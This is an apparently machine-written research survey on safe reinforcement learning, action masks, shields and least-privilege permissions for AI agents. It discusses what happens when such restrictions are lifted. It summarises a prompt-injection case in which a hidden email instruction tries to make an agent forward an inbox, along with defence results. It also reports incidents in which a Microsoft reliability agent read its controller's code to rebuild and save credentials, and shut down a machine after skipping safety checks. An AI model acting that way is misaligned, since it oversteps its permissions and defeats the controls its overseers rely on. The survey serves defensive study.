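Suppose a draft earns 1 point and the company wants to keep 90% of its usual reward. Each draft adds 0.1 to the margin, and a trial that earns nothing subtracts 0.9. Nine drafts offset one failed trial, so one action in ten can be a trial. If a trial earns 0.5, it subtracts only 0.4, and one action in five can be a trial.

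The agent doesn't know what a trial will earn, so the algorithm uses confidence intervals. At each step, it picks the action with the highest upper bound. It then calculates the margin that would be left if that action and all earlier ones were worth only their lower bounds. The agent takes the action if this margin is zero or more, and otherwise takes the usual one. An untried action has a lower bound of 0, so the office agent would write nine drafts before it could send its first message.

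The lower bound rises slowly. Under the simplest formula that Wu and colleagues give, with one alternative action and 95% confidence, an action that averages 0.8 has a lower bound of 0 for its first 45 trials. During those trials, the algorithm counts even successful messages as worth 0.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent keeps to the rule at every step. Apart from a factor that grows slowly with time, the reward lost to this caution is at most proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternative actions. Halving the loss that the company will accept therefore doubles this limit. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

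*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a version that checks the rule only at set times, as a manager might review results every few days. This is closer to a system of stages, but it allows losses to bunch up between checks. With a review after every 100 tasks, the office agent could fail at its first 10 messages, write 90 good drafts and still pass.

None of this protects against irreversible harm. The method assumes average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it treats a failed message as no worse than one wasted draft. If a message lost a customer, and that were as bad as losing 100 points, the company would need 1,009 drafts to make up for it. The algorithm would not wait that long, because it assumes the worst possible result is 0.

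A good record can also make up for a long run of failures. After 10,000 drafts, the margin would be 1,000 points, enough to offset 1,111 worthless messages in a row. Customers would receive those messages, even though it was the company that earned the margin.

The usual action may not be a safe fallback either. Wu and colleagues study tasks in which one choice does not affect the next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that, in longer tasks, a trial can create situations from which even the usual policy has trouble recovering. If the office agent deletes a customer's order history, going back to drafting won't help it answer that customer's questions.

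One response is to evaluate a new policy on existing data before using it. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) does this, but its method implicitly requires the old policy to have explored enough, which a restricted agent has not done.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) presents a method for preventing agents from repeating a catastrophic action, though not from taking it the first time. The method stores each catastrophic action in a table with the situation in which it occurred, and blocks that combination for every agent that shares the table. In a simple test environment, it led to fewer catastrophic actions and higher rewards than a standard algorithm.

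The method depends on situations repeating exactly, the list of catastrophes being short, and the agent learning immediately which action caused the harm. Office work meets few of these conditions. No two complaints are quite the same, and a customer may leave months after receiving a bad message. Blocking later deletions also doesn't restore an archive the agent has already deleted.

### Teachers that gradually step back

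A supervisor can also let the agent make mistakes but step in before they do harm. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch the child. In their method, an automatic teacher chooses from a set of interventions, each of which moves the learner to safety when it enters one of a set of trigger situations. The learner gets no reward for being rescued, and rescues count against a limit, so it has a reason to stop needing them.

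The teacher switches to the next intervention when the learner's average reward is high enough and its rescues are rare enough. The researchers prove that training causes no harm if the trigger situations surround every unsafe one, so that no single action can skip past them. They also prove that if the rescues and failures allowed during training total no more than the limit on failures, the learner stays within that limit after the teacher leaves. This holds because, at worst, every rescue would have been a failure without the teacher.

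The researchers tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the Moon. The interventions kept it inside either a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad. The best schedule the teacher found started with the narrow funnel and then switched to the wide one.

| Training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures afterwards | Average failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
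| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

Training in stages prevented almost all crashes during training but slightly lowered the pilot's final performance. The trained pilot still failed about one time in ten.

Another test, on a grid with dangerous lakes, suggests that supervisors can be too helpful. Learners soon stopped improving when a rescue put them back where they had been one step earlier, because they could recover from mistakes that would be final in actual use. The best schedule began with these rescues and later sent the learner back to the start instead. The office agent could likewise come to depend on an employee who quietly corrected every bad message. In a later stage, the employee should stop the message and give it a bad grade.

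Trying permissions in stages has practical difficulties. The teacher found its schedule for the grid by training 30 learners one after another, which is easy in a simulation but hard in an office. Review also has to catch every serious mistake. If an employee checks each message before it goes out, the agent only learns how customers respond to the messages the employee approved.

### Growing the set of actions

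Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, start an agent with a small set of actions and add more as it learns. They aim to speed up learning in simulators, where failed trials do no harm. Extra actions can't lower the best possible score, because the agent can ignore them, but an agent that starts with too many choices may never find a good policy.

Researchers trained agents on two simple control tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. Agents that could choose from a fine range of forces from the start almost never reached the goal. Agents limited to coarse forces reached it but wasted energy, while those that started with coarse forces and gained finer ones later reached it using less energy.

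The method learns a separate value estimate for each set of actions, all at the same time. Data from the smaller sets remain valid for the larger ones. Each new action inherits its starting value from a "parent", a similar action in the smaller set:

$$Q_{\ell+1}(s,a) = Q_{\ell}(s,\mathrm{parent}(a)) + \Delta_{\ell}(s,a)$$

The correction Δ starts close to zero, and the agent adjusts it with experience. If a 30% refund has a value of 6, a 40% refund also starts with a value of about 6 instead of an arbitrary one.

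The researchers also tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft, with 50 to 100 units on each side. At first, all the agent's units had to take the same action. Later they could act in two groups, and then in four. Agents trained this way consistently beat agents that had one group throughout or four groups from the start. Removing the inherited values caused the most striking failure in the study. Adding a further stage with eight groups made final performance slightly worse.

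For the office agent, the parent of "send" would presumably be "draft". If drafting is valued at 6, sending would also start at about 6, so the agent would soon try it. This avoids the arbitrary starting values that make some agents send immediately and others never send. But the agent would also treat sending as no riskier than drafting until it learned otherwise, which makes sense only if early mistakes do little harm.

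The rule for moving to the next stage also needs to change. Farquhar and colleagues follow a fixed timetable. *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) uses masks to unlock 504 movement actions over four stages. Each stage lasts at least 50 blocks of training and normally ends when progress levels off, but after 250 blocks the agent moves on regardless. This limit keeps a simulated agent from getting stuck, but in an office it would give wider permissions to an agent that had never met the condition for them. Even an agent that met the normal condition would only have stopped improving, and might still be unsafe.

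### The drop when live learning begins

Live trials are most useful if the agent learns from them, but this often makes the agent worse at first. A company might train its agent pessimistically on the log and then continue training it on live results, which is called fine-tuning. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, studied why performance can drop when fine-tuning begins. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it in a bowl. An agent trained with conservative Q-learning started fine-tuning with a success rate of about 50%, then lost much of its skill and took a long time to recover.

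The cause was the scale of its value estimates. Suppose a careful draft is worth 6, but pessimistic training has pushed the agent's estimate down to 1. During fine-tuning, the agent tries a curt reply worth 2, and the live results bring its estimate for that reply close to 2. The agent then switches to the curt reply because it has the higher estimate. Performance recovers only when the estimates for good actions rise to a realistic level. In the robot task, performance recovered as the estimates adjusted to the true range.

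The remedy is to keep pessimism from pushing estimates unrealistically low. Cal-QL does this by changing the term that conservative Q-learning adds to the usual training error. The new term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the log. Once an estimate falls below that value, the term stops pushing it down. If the old policy was worth 5, the careful draft's estimate would stay at about 5 or above, and the curt reply worth 2 would not replace it. The change takes one line of code.

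Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 simulated tasks, including one in which a robot hand turns a pen. They also tried turning off the pessimism when live training began.

| Method | Average score, before and after fine-tuning | Pen task, before and after | Average shortfall during fine-tuning (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 42 → 71 | 55 → 13 | 0.41 |
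| Conservative at first, then no pessimism | 42 → 29 | 48 → 10 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 → 90 | 79 → 99 | 0.22 |

Simply removing the pessimism was the worst of these options. A company might be tempted to do this when it grants new permissions, because a pessimistic agent would otherwise leave them unused.

The drop is more likely with narrow data. The researchers trained agents to steer a four-legged robot through a maze, using data from a controller that always steered the robot from the same starting point to the same goal. Performance with conservative Q-learning dropped sharply when fine-tuning began and never recovered, while Cal-QL showed no drop. With more varied data, the two methods performed about equally well. The office agent's log is narrow by design, so the agent could well have the same problem.

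But Cal-QL does not solve the problem of a blocked action. In these experiments, the agents had the same actions before and after fine-tuning, and the researchers leave cases where the task changes to future work. The floor on estimates might even make an agent quicker to try a newly permitted action. If a draft is worth 6 and pessimism lowers the estimate for sending only to 5, the agent may try sending much sooner than if the estimate were −3.

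*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) uses a different method, WSRL. The trained agent first acts for 5,000 steps to collect fresh data, then learns from live experience without the old log. Its performance still dips at the start, but it recovers much faster than with conservative Q-learning or Cal-QL. The quick recovery suggests that the dip does not erase what the agent learned from the log. According to the paper, every method that discards the old data will show an initial drop in at least some combinations of environment and log.

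A simulated robot can take 5,000 steps without hurting anyone, but 5,000 messages from an office agent would reach real people. The company could first let the agent send messages without further training, and start fine-tuning it only after reviewing the results. If performance fell, the company would have a better idea of whether the new permission or the new training caused it.

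## The view that the restriction should stay

The office agent earned good grades for six months while it could not send anything, so those grades measure how the agent performs with the restriction in place. If the company removes the restriction, it will be using a system that nobody has tested, even though the network is the same.

Supporters of this view would keep the restriction for as long as the agent is in use. Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of safe reinforcement learning requires the agent to satisfy the safety specification both during and after learning.

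An agent can depend directly on such outside components. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) gave some agents an extra input listing the situations they might be in. Those agents can't run if a developer removes the component that supplies the list.

The argument for keeping the restriction is weaker if the company can see what the agent attempts. If the agent has never triggered an override in thousands of tasks, removing the override would probably change little at first. A mask or a missing tool doesn't provide this evidence, because the agent can't attempt the restricted action.

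### Building a shield

To build a shield, a developer needs a safety specification and a rough model of what the environment can do. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank example, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the model, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn for itself.

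A program then builds the shield in four steps:

1. It turns the specification and the model into diagrams of states and the moves between them, and combines the two. The combined diagram for the tank has 602 states.
2. It treats the result as a game. The environment makes any move that the model allows, the agent's side answers with an action, and the agent's side loses if it ever breaks the specification.
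3. It finds every state from which the agent's side can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each of these states, the shield allows the actions that are certain to lead to another such state and blocks the rest.

The shield lets the valve open only at 93 litres or below, because an open valve could add 6 litres in three seconds if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level would reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. A closed valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

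Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never breaks the specification and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation, whatever the agent did next. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns, so as long as the shield stays on, even a very inaccurate network estimate for a blocked action does not affect safety.

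### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee fails if the environment does something the model rules out. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. Any such move counts as a win for the agent's side in the game, so the shield offers no protection from that point on.

Carr and colleagues work out how much a developer has to know. The shield doesn't need to know how likely anything is, only what is possible. For a rule that only lists things to avoid, the model must satisfy

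$$P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P'(s' \mid s,a) > 0$$

where P is the true probability that action a leads from situation s to s′, and P′ is the probability in the model. Everything that can happen must therefore appear in the model. The model may also include things that never happen, which can make the shield stricter but not less safe. If the rule also requires that the agent can still reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the possible moves, because an imaginary one could make a dead end look like a way out.

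The shield also works when the agent can't see everything. It keeps track of every situation the agent might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In one test, an agent had to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot that was often out of sight. When the shield blocked two of its moves, the agent scanned the grid for more information. Similarly, an office agent that couldn't tell whether an address belonged to a customer or a competitor would have to look it up before sending anything.

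Across six grid-based tasks, agents without a shield broke the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and agents with a shield never did. But these were small worlds whose rules the researchers knew, and nobody has a comparable model of how customers react to messages. A shield could enforce "no attachment leaves the company", because a program can check that before the message goes out, but it could not enforce "no message offends a customer".

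### Least privilege for software agents

Developers of software agents usually limit what the agent can reach rather than model its environment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines the principle of least privilege as giving a program or person only the access needed for its stated function. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* traces this ideal to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task, however, arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each time.

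In practice, permissions are often much broader than needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had more access than they needed.

The check has to happen outside the language model because anything the agent reads can influence what it does. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that compares every tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether

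$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow. If the condition holds, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is a widening, and someone has to approve it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks it to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs approval to read mail and post to Slack. Once it has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The language model may follow this instruction and propose permission to send email, but that would widen the permissions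 again, so the approver can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted attacks. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. The first set of rules alone reduced this to 2.5%, and updating the rules reduced it to 1.0%, even when the system automatically approved every change that widened permissions. With a human reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be careful, no attacks succeeded. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Progent with handwritten rules either.

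The effect on ordinary work is less clear. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) reran Progent for *AgentCap* and found that it completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 73.6% for an undefended agent. The rules often allowed only the values that the language model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. The two researchers were testing a rival system with handwritten rules, but the cause they identify is plausible because a rule written before the work starts will miss some of what the work turns out to need.

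### Microsoft's reliability agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), the Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal describe what they learned from running it for a year. They assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, with or without an attacker.

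The paper describes four incidents, none of which involved an attack. In one, the agent's temporary GitHub login expired during a test. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it, and saved the new credentials for later use. In another, the agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe and went ahead with the shutdown.

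The engineers responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent's code now runs on a separate virtual machine that can connect only to approved destinations. The agent now holds placeholders instead of real credentials, and a service outside the machine exchanges them for the real ones. The agent can read freely, but it needs human approval for every change and can't delete anything.

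The login incident supports enforcement outside the model, since the agent could get around a control whose code it could read. The shutdown is a harder case because the agent had permission for that action but took it at the wrong time, which a list of permitted actions can't prevent. Microsoft is therefore building a separate check that considers the operation, its target and the evidence for it, though the engineers call this the least settled part of their design. Their account is informative about how agents fail but has no figures on how much the changes reduced failures.

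They also report gaps that they have since closed. In one case, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. Even a permanent restriction therefore needs maintenance, because each new tool may give the agent another way to do what was blocked.

### What a permanent restriction costs

If sending a message is worth 8 points to the company and drafting one is worth 6, a permanent restriction loses the company 2 points per message, as does a permission the agent never uses. Suppose a bad message can drive away a customer worth 10,000 points. The restriction is then worth keeping only if, without it, this would happen more than once in 5,000 messages.

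Shields can be especially restrictive because they ignore probability. A shield that only tracks which outcomes are possible has to block a move with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, just as it blocks one that is certain to cause a crash. In Carr and colleagues' test with the faster robot, the shield blocked moves that very rarely led to a collision. Unshielded agents took those moves and earned almost as much reward as shielded ones.

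Restrictions can also interfere with legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that one of their own customer-service rules made it impossible to delete a customer record, because the steps required before a deletion conflicted with a ban on combining certain permissions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, their system reduced the success rate of attacks on agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero, but the agents also completed 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks when there was no attack. The system in Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reduced successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

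A list of approved cases is bound to block some legitimate new cases. In a small banking test, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that a strict list reduced task success from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The attacks failed even without the list, so the list had no benefit in this test.

Even a careful developer may not be able to identify the least privilege a task requires. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes cases where either of two permissions would be enough for a task and neither includes the other. For example, an agent might be able to do a job with either read access to every folder or full access to one. General-purpose agents make this harder. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that such an agent can act like almost any program, and that the person giving it tasks may know nothing about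 security.

Human approval avoids some of these errors but takes time. An employee who spends 30 seconds reviewing each of 200 messages a day spends 100 minutes on reviews. Mehta and Agarwal object that a person who approves every meaningful action is still operating the system, one click at a time. In Progent, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer would see far fewer requests than if every call needed approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how a user tired of too many prompts can choose "Always Allow" for a file search needed for one email, leaving the permission in place after the email is sent.

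### Access for one task

A middle position is to grant access for a single task and then withdraw it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an agent that only needs to read one code repository. Read-only access would stop an attack that depends on writing, but the user's next task, fixing a failed build, requires write access. A permanent permission broad enough for both tasks would leave the first one exposed to that attack.

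*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls the alternative just-in-time provisioning. The system grants authority only when a specific action needs it, after checking the user, the rules and the details of the call. To make its first request, the agent gets a credential that proves its identity and permits nothing else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this approach for high-stakes work such as healthcare, with human approval where appropriate and automatic withdrawal of access.

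Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking rules show how narrow such a grant can be. A permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must have checked the balance first, and the recipient can't come solely from untrusted text. The agent also needs a trust score of at least 0.8, which is its starting score. Each refused or suspicious action multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal action raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1. A single refusal at the starting score lowers it to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal actions before it can send money again.

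Microsoft's documentation describes a similar arrangement for actions the agent has no permission to take. The user sees the details and can approve the action, which then runs with the user's own credentials. The system does not keep those credentials afterwards. Customers can also loosen the restriction for longer. Microsoft suggests they start by having a person approve the changes the agent proposes, then switch to autonomous operation once they trust the pattern. This is closer to widening permissions in stages than to a permanent restriction.

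Temporary access limits how often an agent can use a dangerous action, but not how much harm one use can do. Thirty seconds is long enough for the office agent to delete an archive, so the company would still need a backup. But 50 single-message grants would give the company 50 records of sent messages, though these would probably make the agent look better than it is, because someone had approved each message.

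## What agents did when restrictions were removed

A few research groups have trained agents with some actions blocked, then removed the mask or shield and measured the agents' performance again. Some agents failed almost completely, some still worked but performed worse, and some almost never did what the restriction had prevented. All of these tests took place in games or simulations.

### A mask removed in a strategy game

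Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in their resource-gathering game, then had them play without it. The agent earns 1 point when a worker picks up a resource and another when the worker brings it to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step, the agent selects a unit by choosing a square on the map, then chooses its action. The mask ruled out squares that held no unit the agent could use. The figures are averages over four training runs per map.

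| Map size | Score with the mask | Score without it | Invalid squares chosen per game without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The number of masked options probably explains much of the difference between small and large maps. The agent usually has two usable units, so the mask covers 14 squares on the smallest map and 574 on the largest. Suppose training gives the best unit a softmax value (e raised to its score) of 190 and leaves every other square at 1. Without the mask, the agent picks the best unit with a probability of 190/205, or 93%, on the smallest map, but only 190/765, or 25%, on the largest. Its preference for that unit is equally strong on both maps, but on the largest, the small probabilities of the other squares add up to 75%. By the same reasoning, a company that gives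 its agent fifty new tools at once should expect more stray calls than one that adds a single tool.

The agents had still learned something about which units to choose. On the largest map, they picked a usable unit in about 50 of 200 steps, whereas random guessing would pick one less than once per game. They also did far better than agents trained without a mask, which scored 1 or less on the three larger maps whether or not they lost points for invalid attempts.

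Longer training under the mask seems to have helped on the smaller maps. Agents playing without the mask reached a score of 40 on those maps only after 76% and 94% of training, compared with 9% and 11% for agents playing with it. The earlier four-action example showed the same effect.

The mask covered only two of the eight parts of each command, namely which unit to use and which unit to attack. The agents could make invalid choices in the other six throughout training, so they had a chance to learn from those mistakes. An invalid choice in this game only loses the agent a step, so the experiment measures wasted effort rather than harm. An office agent that made 150 mistaken choices in 200 steps would be a serious problem if each one sent an email.

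### A collapse in a survival game

Zabounidis and colleagues report a much larger drop in Craftax. They tested a network without memory, one with a recurrent memory, and a hybrid that includes a transformer layer. Each score is an average over four training runs, with 10,240 test games per run.

| Mask during training | Mask during the test | No memory | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
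| True mask | True mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| True mask | Unclear | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| True mask, plus training to predict it | True mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| True mask, plus training to predict it | Predicted mask | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| None | None | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |

Every achievement in Craftax adds at least 1 point to the score, and every lost point of health subtracts 0.1. An agent that achieves nothing and loses nine points of health therefore scores −0.9.

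It is unclear what replaced the true mask for the agents that scored −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues list these scores under predicted masks, but the agents had no trained predictor, which the appendix gives as the reason for the collapse. If the researchers removed the mask, the scores show how the agents behave with all 43 actions available. If an untrained predictor supplied the mask, it may have blocked useful actions roughly at random, and the collapse would mainly show the effect of a bad mask.

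Other measurements make it plausible that removing the mask alone explains the scores. Early in training, masked agents gave descending a probability of about 30–50% in places where they could not descend. Only five to eight actions are possible in a typical situation and the others do nothing, so an unmasked agent could waste most of its steps while monsters or hunger killed it. But all three designs scored −0.9 with almost no variation between runs, which is harder to explain this way because an agent that sometimes picked a possible action should occasionally achieve something.

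Results were less extreme on a simpler task, MiniHack Corridor-5, in which the agent has to open doors and pass through a series of rooms to reach a staircase. Agents that scored 0.9 to 1.0 with the true mask scored 0.1 to 0.3 without it, so they still reached the stairs some of the time. Here too, it is unclear what replaced the mask.

Agents with a trained predictor did much better. The predictor learned from correct answers based on the game's rules, and in the test it allowed any action it rated more than 50% likely to be possible. The hybrid agent scored 43.2 with these predictions and 48.8 with the true mask. Agents trained without any mask scored 43.9, so the predictor brought the hybrid agent to about their level but not above it.

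The predictor also has to be right about the actions that matter most. The version that scored 43.2 was trained with more weight on errors that would change the agent's behaviour. When training counted errors about every action equally, the hybrid agent scored only 21.2 with its predicted mask.

The company could try something similar by having an employee label each draft as ready to send or not. The agent could then learn to predict these labels and use its predictions as its own mask. But it would learn only what the employee would approve, not how customers react, and the labels would have to be collected before the restriction was lifted.

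### Removing a shield at once or gradually

In the simulated tasks that Carr and colleagues used, forbidden moves were harmful. Agents had to cross small grids while avoiding hazards such as traps, running out of fuel and collisions with other robots. The researchers trained some agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then removed it either suddenly or gradually. The agents kept learning until they had completed 5,000 episodes in total. The table shows averages over six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

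| Treatment | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield at any time | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations after sudden removal occurred in the remaining 4,000, or 47% of those episodes. Agents that never had a shield committed violations in 63% of all episodes. The shield worked as a mask, and the agents had never experienced the consequences of the moves it blocked.

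Training with the shield still had some lasting benefit. Rewards are rare in these tasks, and a shielded agent finds them more often because it survives longer. In the maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, but with the shield it reached the exit after about 47. When agents suddenly lost the shield, they had therefore already learned some good routes, and they ended up with about half as many violations as agents that had never had it.

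To remove the shield gradually, the researchers applied it with probability p and lowered p from 1 to 0 over time. When the shield is off, a forbidden move goes through and the agent receives the penalty, which is 1,000 points in several of the tasks. Attempts that the shield used to block therefore start to have consequences, but only a few do at first.

Suppose an agent would choose a dangerous action in 5% of its moves, and an episode has 50 moves. The shield is switched on or off at random at each move. If the shield is removed all at once, about 92% of episodes contain a violation. If it is still on for 99% of moves, only about 2.5% do. Each violation makes the agent less likely to choose that action again. If the probability has fallen to 0.01% by the time the shield is on for half of the moves, about 0.25% of episodes contain a violation.

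The shield has to be phased out more slowly than the agent learns. If the shield was on for half of the agent's moves and the agent still chose the dangerous action 5% of the time, about 72% of episodes would contain a violation. Carr and colleagues lowered p, the probability that the shield is on, at a set rate. A company would probably do better to lower it only while violations stayed rare, and to raise it again if they became more common.

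The 5 violations after learning are better evidence of what the agents had learned than the 27 during gradual removal, when the shield was still providing some protection. These figures come from a single learning algorithm in worlds with at most about 6,000 states. In the researchers' graphs of this test, the agents lost the shield but kept the information it used, an extra input listing the situations they might be in.

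Removing restrictions gradually also requires accepting a few violations. Carr and colleagues recommend it when a shield is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. An agent that deleted 27 archives could ruin a company, whereas 27 crashes in a simulation do no harm.

The office agent could go through the same process if the company let 1% of its attempted messages go out and saved the rest as drafts. With 200 attempts a day, two messages would reach customers. The agent would learn from them only if it tried to send messages and its grades reflected the customers' reactions. Those reactions may come much later than the penalties in the grid tasks, which were immediate.

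### Penalties for blocked attempts

An agent can also learn to avoid a blocked action without ever carrying it out. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present a method that penalises attempts from the start of training. It requires a backup policy that is usually safe, such as braking. Each time the agent proposes an action, the method does the following:

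1. It estimates the probability of an eventual failure if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy then takes over.
2. It compares this with the estimated probability if the backup policy acts immediately.
3. If the proposed action is worse by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.
4. In the training data, the attempt earns −1 and ends the task, so the agent also misses out on all later rewards.

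Wagener and colleagues prove two limits that apply once the intervention is gone. The first concerns lost value and the second the probability of failure:

$$V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

$$F^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; F_{\text{backup}} + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\; 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

V* is the value of a comparison policy, such as the best safe one, and P is the probability that this policy would have triggered an intervention, with early interventions counting for more. The trained agent has value V^π̂ and failure probability F^π̂, and F_backup is the estimated failure probability of the backup policy. ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible value in its training task, including penalties. σ allows for errors in the failure estimates.

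Rewards run from 0 to 1, so when γ is 0.99, the largest possible total value is 100 and the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 200. If the best policy has a 1% probability of triggering an intervention, the agent loses at most 2 points plus ε. The limit is 20 points at 10% and 100 points, the entire value of the task, at 50%. If the best policy for the office agent sends a message in almost every task, P is close to 1, and the guarantee holds even for an agent that has learned nothing useful.

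The safety limit is also useful only under strict conditions. Suppose the backup policy fails 1% of the time, the failure estimates are perfect, the threshold is 0 and ε is 0.02. The agent then fails at most 3% of the time without the intervention. But a threshold of 0.01 adds 1 to the limit, which makes it useless because no probability can exceed 1. An agent that earns 99 points when 100 are possible has an ε of 1, which also makes the limit useless. In one of the researchers' tests the threshold was 0.08, which adds 8, so the theorem did not guarantee the safe behaviour they observed.

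A heavier penalty improves the safety limit, because the general version of the theorem divides ε by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100, an ε of 1 would add only 0.01 to the limit. This assumes the agent learns just as well as before, and Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make the estimates used in training erratic.

The proof also requires that the agent always has an action that the method would not block. Otherwise, the agent may do better by accepting the penalty. Suppose one choice earns 1 point but leads to a situation where every action triggers an intervention, while the alternative earns nothing. With γ at 0.99, the first choice is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the agent learns to prefer it. Without the intervention, this agent would go directly to the failure.

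The researchers tested their method on two simulated robots. One earns rewards for moving quickly around a circle with a radius of 5, but it must stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so it can't follow the whole circle. The researchers tried three ways of estimating the risk of failure, including one that used a model with half the robot's true mass. Over ten training runs each, all three versions had fewer violations during training than standard safe-learning methods, and they earned more reward and were safer once the intervention was removed.

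The second robot was HalfCheetah, which had to run forward while keeping one part of its body within a set height range. One version of the method used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. Two others looked several steps ahead, one with an inaccurate model. Agents trained with the versions that looked ahead were consistently safe without the intervention. The simple rule allowed no violations during training, but agents trained with it were consistently unsafe once the intervention was removed.

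Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simple rule sometimes intervened when the agent had no acceptable action left. The agent could then learn that it had done something wrong but not how to avoid it. A developer who looked only at violations during training would have ranked this version at least as safe as the others, because the interventions were preventing the failures.

### Why the outcomes differed

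The experiments differ in whether the agents received any information about blocked actions before the restriction was fully removed, and in whether they could keep learning afterwards.

| Test | Information about blocked actions | Learning after removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ontañón, mask | None | No | Scores fell by 16–57% |
| Zabounidis and colleagues, mask | None | No | Collapse in Craftax, though the replacement mask is unclear |
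| Zabounidis and colleagues, mask and predictor | Labels for every action | No | Scores close to those of agents trained without a mask |
| Carr and colleagues, sudden removal | None | Yes | Violations in 47% of later training episodes |
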